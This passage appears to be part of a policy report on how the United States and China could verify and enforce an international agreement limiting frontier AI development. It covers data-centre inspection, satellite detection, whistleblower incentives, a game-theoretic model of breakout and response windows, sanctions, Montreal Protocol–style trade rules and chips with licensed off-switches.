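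Inspectors may also be able to test code without reading it. *Confidential computing*, which some leading chips already support, keeps data encrypted, runs only programs that both sides have approved and releases only the result. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes combining it with a neutral data centre that rival governments build and guard together. A developer would send its encrypted model there, a rival government would supply a secret test, and both would learn only whether the model had passed. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

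Harack and colleagues propose instead to put recording devices on the network cables that would fingerprint all the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a method of this kind. The method provides evidence of what a known cluster has done but does not help find an undeclared one.

Engineers have started to build small verification systems. The hardware firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is preparing a pilot that re-runs work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A frontier data centre is thousands of times larger than a rack. The start-up Lucid Computing has a test site where a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Both descriptions come from the developers themselves.

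### Searching for undeclared sites

Large data centres are easy to spot in satellite images because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. A building that size would not normally have an array of cooling towers, so the site stands out. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

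Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. They conclude that sites with at least about 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, but that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 might go undetected if deliberately concealed. The 10,000 threshold is based on one small public study, so intelligence agencies may do better.

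How much a hidden site of 10,000 chips matters depends on the limit. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, the site would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling in about 28 hours, but would need 19 months to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would give investigators more time to find it. The draft's threshold for declaring a cluster, 16 H100s, is about 600 times smaller than what satellites can reliably detect, so enforcing that rule would have to depend on chip tracking and informants.

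Unusual locations add some uncertainty. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a country could put 100,000 H100s under water, but only in demanding conditions. Satellites would probably detect the construction, but a finished site would be much harder to find. Underground sites are easier to maintain and to hide during construction, but may be easier to detect once finished. The study recommends combining several detection methods because no single one would rule out an underwater site.

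People may be the best source of information about hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart rate human intelligence, including spies, whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible within a year. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is then 98% if 200 people know and 33% if 20 do. A state can lower these chances by frightening its staff, selecting them carefully, or automating most of the work so that the project needs fewer people.

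### Watching restricted research

A ban on certain research is much harder to check than a cap on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations in two leading models took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. But researchers need more computing power to confirm that an idea works at large scale, so they are easier to detect at that stage.

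Only tens of thousands of people are skilled enough for frontier research, so inspectors would have a fairly small group to watch. Scher guesses that a credible criminal ban would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

Scher lists 28 measures against three kinds of violators: secret state projects, known companies and individual researchers. For secret projects, he relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence. He suggests rewarding informants as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also promise asylum to an informant's family. International inspectors might need the right to search a suspected site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members that right, but none has used it.

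Known companies could accept resident auditors, as American nuclear power stations have since 1978. An AI system could also review all their code and alert a human only when it found a possible violation. This would work only if developers could not trick the system and inspectors could confirm that it had received all the code. It would also help to examine every training run on a monitored cluster for new methods. A secret group that discovered a method on eight chips would then be caught if it used that method on a large declared cluster.

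Automated research would change which of these measures work. At present a secret project usually needs both experts and computing power, and those experts can reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research, computing power is enough. Inspectors would then have to monitor what AI models are working on, including on small clusters. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but a secret project could copy a capable model much more easily than it could recruit a scientist. Scher is uncertain overall how well countries could verify a research ban and considers secret data centres the most difficult problem.

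### Preparation time and cost

| Method | Time needed | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | None | Scher and Thiergart |
| Human intelligence, including whistleblowers | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Devices on network cables | Perhaps several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| One design for a secure processor added to existing chips | Under 2 years to design and test, then installation | Scher and Thiergart |
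| Verification technology for Plan A | 1 to 2 years | AI Futures Project, as summarised |
| New security features inside chips | Several years | Harack and colleagues |

Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions for verification: developers can train large models across many small sites, algorithms may improve rapidly, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work. Under these conditions, they think states could already verify that they were pooling resources for a common goal. In their view, states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, compliance with detailed rules for AI weapons would be hard to verify.

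Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will on both sides and violators with the resources of a state. They believe that the vast majority of the methods they describe need years of research, but that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. Physical access can often replace the missing technology. Governments that wait for a crisis would therefore have to admit more inspectors than those that prepare early, which could use less intrusive methods.

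The agreement between these assessments is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aaron Scher of MIRI contributed to the Oxford report and wrote or co-wrote the other two. Baker and colleagues provide a partial check. They found plausible ways to overcome every obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could defeat the technical methods until developers substantially improve them.

Money is probably not the main obstacle to inspecting data centres. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts. Placing 20 inspectors at each, at an assumed $300,000 a year per inspector, would cost $3 billion a year. That is about 0.6% of what the largest cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026, according to an estimate cited by Chatham House. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 megawatts would cover 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, a range cited by Koopmanschap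 and Barten, and two inspectors at each would cost $6 billion to $18 billion a year. These figures leave out new equipment and any slowdown in the monitored chips.

### When inspection helps a rival

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is what monitoring reveals. Monitoring has to reveal enough for each state to detect cheating, but if it reveals too much, it can help one state attack or overtake the other. If any monitoring thorough enough to detect cheating would also reveal too much, the states will not make a deal, even if neither plans to cheat.

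Suppose one government insists on a 70% chance of detecting a violation within a month. The other can safely allow inspections that give a 50% chance, but more thorough ones would expose its weak points, so the two cannot agree. If better technology let inspectors reach 80% without exposing anything more, they could.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three cases that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. Limits on large warships worked better because spies could check them, so no government had to admit inspectors. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons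 that each side could monitor from outside.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the argument to AI. Inspectors checking a training limit might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are training. They could then work out how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites its military uses. Consider a data centre with 100,000 H100s that serves customers, researchers and the armed forces:

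| Use | What inspectors need to confirm | What they might also learn | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | The chips only run existing models | Private conversations and business data | Slow connections between groups of chips |
| Research | Training stays within the limit | Methods and the pace of experiments | Tests in a neutral data centre |
| Military | No forbidden training takes place | Wartime capacity and which sites matter most | A separate site with restricted connections |

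Customers are the easiest to protect, because inspectors can check the connections between chips without reading any text. The researchers' methods would be safe only if confidential computing or the network devices worked against a determined state, which nobody has shown. The military part is the hardest. A government could refuse to let inspectors check the chips its armed forces use, but if those were a tenth of the total, the 10,000 chips could exceed the MIRI ceiling in just over a day. An exemption of that size would be easier to tolerate under a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because the same chips would need 19 months to reach it.

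Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, which would make inspections less threatening. Separation would not remove the problem, because it also makes a military site easier for a rival to target.

Daley wants monitoring systems to be *filterable*, meaning that the inspected country can confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. But better analysis may extract more secrets from the same data. Harmless-looking reports, combined with satellite images and hiring records, could reveal when a developer plans to finish its next model. A country that fears this will share less, and its rival will become less certain and demand more access. Improvements in the technology for checking an agreement may therefore make the agreement harder to reach.

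Plan A would avoid much of the problem by making research public. A researcher at METR, writing for Planned Obsolescence, says this would make it almost trivial to see whether companies followed a rule. METR's recent review of the risks at four AI companies was much more cumbersome, because METR had to justify each question in advance and for months only a few of its staff could discuss the answers. But the researcher accepts that full openness would eliminate very valuable trade secrets and a large part of the American lead over China, and therefore expects a more limited system of outside audits.

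### Two precedents from arms control

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons of more than 150 kilotons underground, but they disagreed for years about how to measure the explosions. The Americans wanted to place a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave would crush the cable at a speed that depended on the size of the explosion. The Soviets preferred to measure vibrations from a distance.

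American and Soviet scientists tested both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, measuring one explosion in Nevada in August and another in Kazakhstan in September. In 1990 the governments agreed on detailed rules for verification, and the treaty finally came into force that December. The rules allowed the host country to use a device that kept the cable from picking up information about the bomb's design, an early example of the filtering Daley wants.

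The United States and China could try something similar before they agree on any limit. Each could train a small, harmless model in its own data centre while the other measured power use and network traffic and reran parts of the training. The hosts could also add some undeclared training to see whether the visitors noticed. This would reveal error rates, which matter more than a claim that the equipment works. The precedent gives some hope that technical disputes can be resolved, but the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed on the limit they were learning to measure.

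Better measurements may not settle how much certainty is enough. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

A treaty can end up without inspections if they are too difficult or unwelcome. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspection system. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to add one, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. According to Daley, governments disagreed about commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

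In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. As Daley explains their work, missile silos are easy to recognise and separate from civilian industry, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Large training runs fall in between, because they need a visible industrial site but the site also does legitimate work. Research on eight chips is much closer to the fermenter. A treaty could still ban such research, as the Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons, but members would have far less evidence that others were complying.

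### Whether chip tracking means mass surveillance

Critics of Plan A have called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". They fear that a government able to locate every AI chip could also watch everyone who uses one. Scott Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten) that the rules apply to chip factories, large buyers and data centres. These businesses would have to register, accept inspections and get permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would also have to publish basic information about their work.

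Alexander compares this to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. The rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and few people would say they live in a police state because of them. Alexander guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent. He also expects the AI chip industry's regulatory burden to rise from about the 50th percentile of American industries to about the 95th. A chip expert he consulted estimated a rise from the 20th percentile to the 95th.

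Ordinary computers would mostly stay outside the system. An H100 costs about $40,000, and Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. If production of consumer hardware grew enormously, governments might have to tax it or require chips that cannot train AI. Alexander concedes that Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom. He points out that the Trump administration introduced several checks on chip buyers in January 2026 without a comparable outcry.

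His reply is convincing for rules that cover large data centres. It is less convincing for the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100s, which would subject many universities and small companies to inspection. It also does not cover research bans, since Plan A calls for publishing research instead of prohibiting it. Scher's list of measures includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, lie detectors, sting operations and automated scanning of everything people ask an AI model. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse such measures for political repression. He would have automated systems pass only suspected violations to a human, but this protects privacy only as long as nobody widens the definition of a violation.

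A government could track chips without watching researchers, but each time it lowered the cap on training to offset better algorithms, it would also have to inspect owners with fewer chips.

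## Making it pay to comply

Detecting a violation protects the other parties only if they can respond in time and the violator has something to lose. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. This did not end the programme, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006.

An agreement on AI must therefore meet two conditions. Each government must expect to do better by joining than by racing. And if one government attempts a *breakout*, a secret or open advance beyond the agreed limit, the others must be able to act before the advance becomes decisive. The time they have to act is the *response window*. Gan models both conditions with two countries that pause frontier development for 36 months but continue safety research.

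### Why the response window shrinks

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind when the pause begins. If it secretly resumes development while the leader stays paused, it advances at a speed of

a + δG

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month through diffusion. Suppose its own research contributes 1 unit of speed at first and diffusion contributes 4. The follower starts at a speed of 5, slows to 3 once it has closed half the gap, and is close to 1 at the end. If a stays constant, it catches up after

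T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

which in this case is about 12 months, twice its original lag. Gan's full version, in which research speeds up as computing power and capability grow, also gives 12 months.

During the pause the gap between the two countries stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it makes research twice as fast. A follower that cheats a year into the pause therefore starts with twice the research capacity it had at the beginning and catches up in 8.61 months. If it waits another year to cheat, it needs only 5.74 months. By then the leader has less than half the time to respond that it had at the start of the pause.

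### What deterrence costs

Gan gives each country the same payoffs:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both keep the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

These figures assume that survival is worth 1 to a country and full control over advanced AI another 4. If both countries pause or both race, they split the 4 equally, so each gets 3 if there is no catastrophe. If both pause, the chance of catastrophe is 10% and each loses 0.2 from the delay, so the pause is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each. If both race, the chance of catastrophe rises to 40% and the loss to 0.8, so the race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and without monitoring both countries would cheat.

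Suppose inspectors discover secret projects at an average rate of m per month. Their chance of finding one within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they find it in time, the other country resumes development, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

which means a 32% chance of discovery in time. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance the same.

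Monitoring at rate m costs each country 27m, and each gains only 1.5 by pausing instead of racing. Neither will therefore pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Deterrence must cost no more than either side gains, so the agreement can hold only if

0.383 / w ≤ 0.0556

This requires a window of at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left over |
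|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The countries can make the agreement last longer. If they verify that the follower does as much safety research as the leader, the pause becomes safer and so more valuable. Gan estimates that this would cut the chance of catastrophe during the pause by about a third, which extends cooperation to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The model stops applying at that point, because the scheduled end of the pause would come before a country that cheated could catch up. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader responds slowly, taking two months to restart, cooperation ends at month 10.9.

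A government might still find this kind of deterrence alarming. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of getting away with it. Reducing that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. Even at the start of the pause, that much monitoring would cost about three and a half times what either country gains from the agreement.

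Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months. At Gan's baseline cost of monitoring, the two could not reach an agreement, but at half that cost they could.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan's payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, as are the lag and the catch-up time. Some assumptions affect when cooperation ends much more than others. Doubling the time AI takes to go from automating programming to surpassing human experts in every field moves the end only from month 18.9 to month 19.1, but if computing power doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9.

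The main example also fixes the leader's breakout window at 12 months. But the leader's chips multiply too, so it could break out faster as the pause goes on. If its window shrinks in the same way, the date moves to month 12.4.

The model includes the resources that monitoring takes but not the exposure of secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Adding that exposure would end cooperation sooner and might prevent it altogether. Inspectors in the model also never raise a false alarm.

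Even when both tests are met, cooperation is only one possible equilibrium. If each country expects the other to cheat, both will race, despite having signed the agreement and paid for the monitoring. Officials would still need other ways to build some confidence that the other country will comply.

Finally, Gan treats being overtaken as decisive, but in the main example, a follower that overtakes the paused leader later falls behind again because it no longer has anyone to learn from. Being overtaken matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for instance in a cyberattack.

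Some of the model's conclusions do not depend on its numbers. As long as computing power keeps growing, rivals can lose time to respond even if the visible gap between them stays the same. Freezing the supply of chips along with the AI models would remove the cause of this loss. Cheaper monitoring, faster responses and larger gains from cooperation all help an agreement last. The model cannot reliably estimate how many months a real agreement between the United States and China would last.

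A simpler model shows how much depends on what governments want. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and the value of either catastrophe or defeat at 0. If winning the race is worth V, the chance of catastrophe is p, and the first country to break out wins with probability q, a breakout pays when

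V × (1 − p) × q > 1

With p at 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if a country's chance of winning is above 74% when V is 1.5, or above 56% when V is 2. If p exceeds 1 − 1/V, which is a third when V is 1.5, cheating is not worthwhile even for a country that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/V, which does not follow from their formula. They concede that most governments would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, and that this could make cheating more tempting than their model suggests.

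### Responses and rewards

| Measure | Who could use it | How soon it would work | Credible between the United States and China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | Either country alone | Weeks, if chips and staff are ready | Yes, unless a race looks too dangerous |
| Economic sanctions | Any large economy, preferably with allies | Months to years | Partly, since both would suffer |
| Trade measures against non-members | Members together | Years | Weak against either, strong against smaller countries |
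| Refusing new chips | The United States and other chip-producing states | One to three years | Yes, but Washington already does much of this |
| Closing cloud accounts | The government where the provider is based | Hours or days | Yes, for rented chips only |
| Withdrawing shared benefits | Whoever provides them | Days to years | Yes, if the provider can stop them cheaply |
| Shutting off chips | Everyone who holds a key | Days | Probably, if the hardware works |

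The times and judgements of credibility are rough estimates. Only a few of the measures could work within a seven-month window. The slower ones are still useful for persuading countries to join and discouraging them from planning a breakout.

Resuming development is the simplest response because it requires no allies, votes or weapons. The threat to do so is credible as long as the injured country prefers racing to waiting, as in Gan's example, where racing has a payoff of 1.0 and waiting 0.6. It stops being credible if a race is dangerous enough. In Gan's separate simulation, a full-speed race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race it. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of joint safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

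Each country would also have to keep chips and researchers ready to restart development, which its rival could mistake for preparations to cheat. And restarting is too drastic a response to a minor violation. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country caught committing one could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to restore trust.

### Sanctions and force

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for enforcing an AI agreement and treat severe economic sanctions as the baseline. Sanctions can impose large costs, but they usually work slowly. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran accepted a deal to limit the programme in July 2015.

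Sanctions on the United States or China would be even harder to sustain. Either could veto them at the Security Council, and both can retaliate. Their truce of October 2025 suggests that each country's export controls had hurt the other. If great powers can't shut off each other's chips, Finke expects them to comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is worth more to a country that still gains from trade, and Finke is unsure whether countries with advanced AI would still gain from it.

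The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues starts with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and allows members to disrupt a dangerous project if these fail. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to enforce the agreement against others. This seems plausible when the target is a small country with few allies, but less convincing when it is a nuclear power, because a leader who fears extinction from AI has similar reasons to fear nuclear war.

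A more radical way to lengthen the response window is to dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. According to Scher and colleagues, a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what a breakout requires. They rejected this option because people would lose the AI services they already use.

### How the Montreal Protocol used trade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known case of a treaty using trade to attract members. It required members to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members by January 1990. Members later agreed to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members from 1993. They also drew up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and aerosol cans, that they would no longer import from non-members. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the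 treaty's limits.

Under these rules, a country outside the treaty lost foreign suppliers and customers, and a manufacturer gained little by moving there to escape the limits. Members' threat to enforce the bans was credible because the bans protected their own companies from competitors that still used the cheaper chemicals. South Korea, a large exporter of appliances and electronics, joined in 1992.

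Members of the Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-depleting chemicals, also offered rewards. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could delay their cuts by ten years. In 1990 the members created a fund to help these countries pay for substitutes, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Nearly every country eventually joined, but substitutes for the chemicals were available or in development, whereas a country that gave up frontier AI would have no comparable substitute.

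Researchers have proposed similar rules for AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that states could refuse AI imports from countries that an international body has not certified, much as they bar flights from places that fail aviation standards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a version in which a country could get certified only if it restricted its own trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Staying out would then become more expensive with each country that joined.

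The ozone treaty also suggests that trade rules for AI would be easier to enforce if they covered models, cloud services and chips, and left out everything people make with them. The treaty's members considered banning goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a solvent, and decided that this was impractical. AI has the same problem on a larger scale. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for the chemicals, but they can't tell by inspecting a car whether it was designed with the help of a forbidden model.

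The Montreal Protocol's first import ban took effect more than two years after governments signed the treaty. Trade measures this slow can help bring countries into an agreement, but they cannot stop a breakout. They also depend on large markets taking part. If the United States and China both joined, most other countries would have to take the threat of trade restrictions seriously. If one stayed out, many countries would refuse to cut off trade with it.

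### Paying with chips, models and money

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) finds that security agreements often give states benefits in return for joining and staying. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out, for example, that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology if they break the rules. Members of an AI agreement could get access to computing power or advanced models on the same terms.

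Gan's formulas suggest that rewards can be more efficient than punishments. If each country gets a benefit worth 0.1 that it would lose by breaking out, the shortest workable response window falls from 6.89 months to about 5.4, roughly the same reduction as matched safety research produces. A penalty for cheats whom inspectors catch in time would have to be worth about 0.5 to shorten the window as much. The benefit gives both countries more to lose and makes them willing to pay for more monitoring, whereas the penalty hurts only a cheat who gets caught. If a cheat can keep collecting the benefit in secret, the window falls only to about 6.1 months.

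Chips are a risky reward because they make the recipient better at breaking out. If the leader supplied enough chips to equalize computing power, the follower would be much closer to the case in which it catches up in 4.4 months. The reward could therefore eliminate the response window it was meant to protect. Medicines, finished AI services or tariff relief would avoid this problem.

Renting out computing is safer than selling chips because the provider can suspend an account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* ranks such controls among the more practical enforcement methods it covers. But providers have to know who their customers are, and an executive order by President Biden that called for identity checks on foreign customers is no longer in force. China would also have reason to value rented computing less than chips it owns, since Washington could cut off access during an unrelated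 dispute.

The follower can also offer the leader concessions to join an agreement. In Aarne and Petrie's example, with V at 1.5 and p at 10%, a leader with an 80% chance of winning expects 1.08 from a race and 1 from an agreement. A concession worth a little over 0.08 would make the agreement the better choice for the leader. China might offer minerals or wider access for inspectors. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that sharing benefits may also appeal to leading countries that want a larger share of the world market.

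### Chips that rivals can switch off

The fastest form of enforcement would be chips that need a rival's regular approval to keep working, as in Plan A. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each new AI chip. Each circuit would work like this:

1. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority.
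2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations.
4. When the allowance runs out, the circuit blocks the part of the chip it controls.

The chip stops when the licences stop coming, so nobody has to find it or send it a signal. Licences could last for days, so that a broken connection would not shut down a data centre immediately. Ten thousand circuits enforcing the licences would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100. A thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the rest of the chip.

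Petrie designed the system mainly to stop a secret private project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. A state that designs or manufactures its own chips would be harder to stop. Inspectors could take finished chips apart to look for tampering. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors sampled one chip in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered chips. Two rival blocs could also each supply a security processor for the chip, which would work only if both agreed.

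The keys could serve different purposes. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the chip-producing allies could withhold the signal from a diverted batch of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a narrower version in which chips begin a large training run only after every party has signed it, and compares this to the locks on nuclear weapons.

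Refusing to sign a chip licence is a more credible threat than bombing a data centre, and one that a country can reverse. But governments could also use it for blackmail. If American and Chinese chips needed both governments' approval, either could threaten the other's data centres in a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan. If one approval were enough, each government could license its own chips, and the other could not shut them down. Adding more key holders helps somewhat, though with three blocs and majority rule, two could act together against the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting chips run small jobs and approved models without a new licence, so that a dispute would stop research but leave hospitals and banks working. They expect this to be very difficult in early versions.

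Shut-off hardware could even make an agreement less stable. If one country secretly found a way around the restrictions, its rivals would lose time unlocking their own chips. Under an agreement that relied only on verification, they could resume development as soon as they discovered the breakout. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification alone would probably be more stable, unless a breakout could do decisive damage within hours.

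None of this would work on the chips that companies already own. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, and every new chip had an off-switch, today's chips would provide only a sixteenth of total computing power after two years. But there would still be millions of them, and the new chips would first take years to design.

Until then, a government under suspicion could cut the power to a data centre and let its rival confirm the shutdown. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests checking electricity use, backup generators and possibly heat. Cameras or visits could confirm that an operator had unplugged individual servers. The accused country would have to cooperate, so these measures could not stop a determined cheat, but they would give an innocent country a way to calm a crisis while inspectors investigated.
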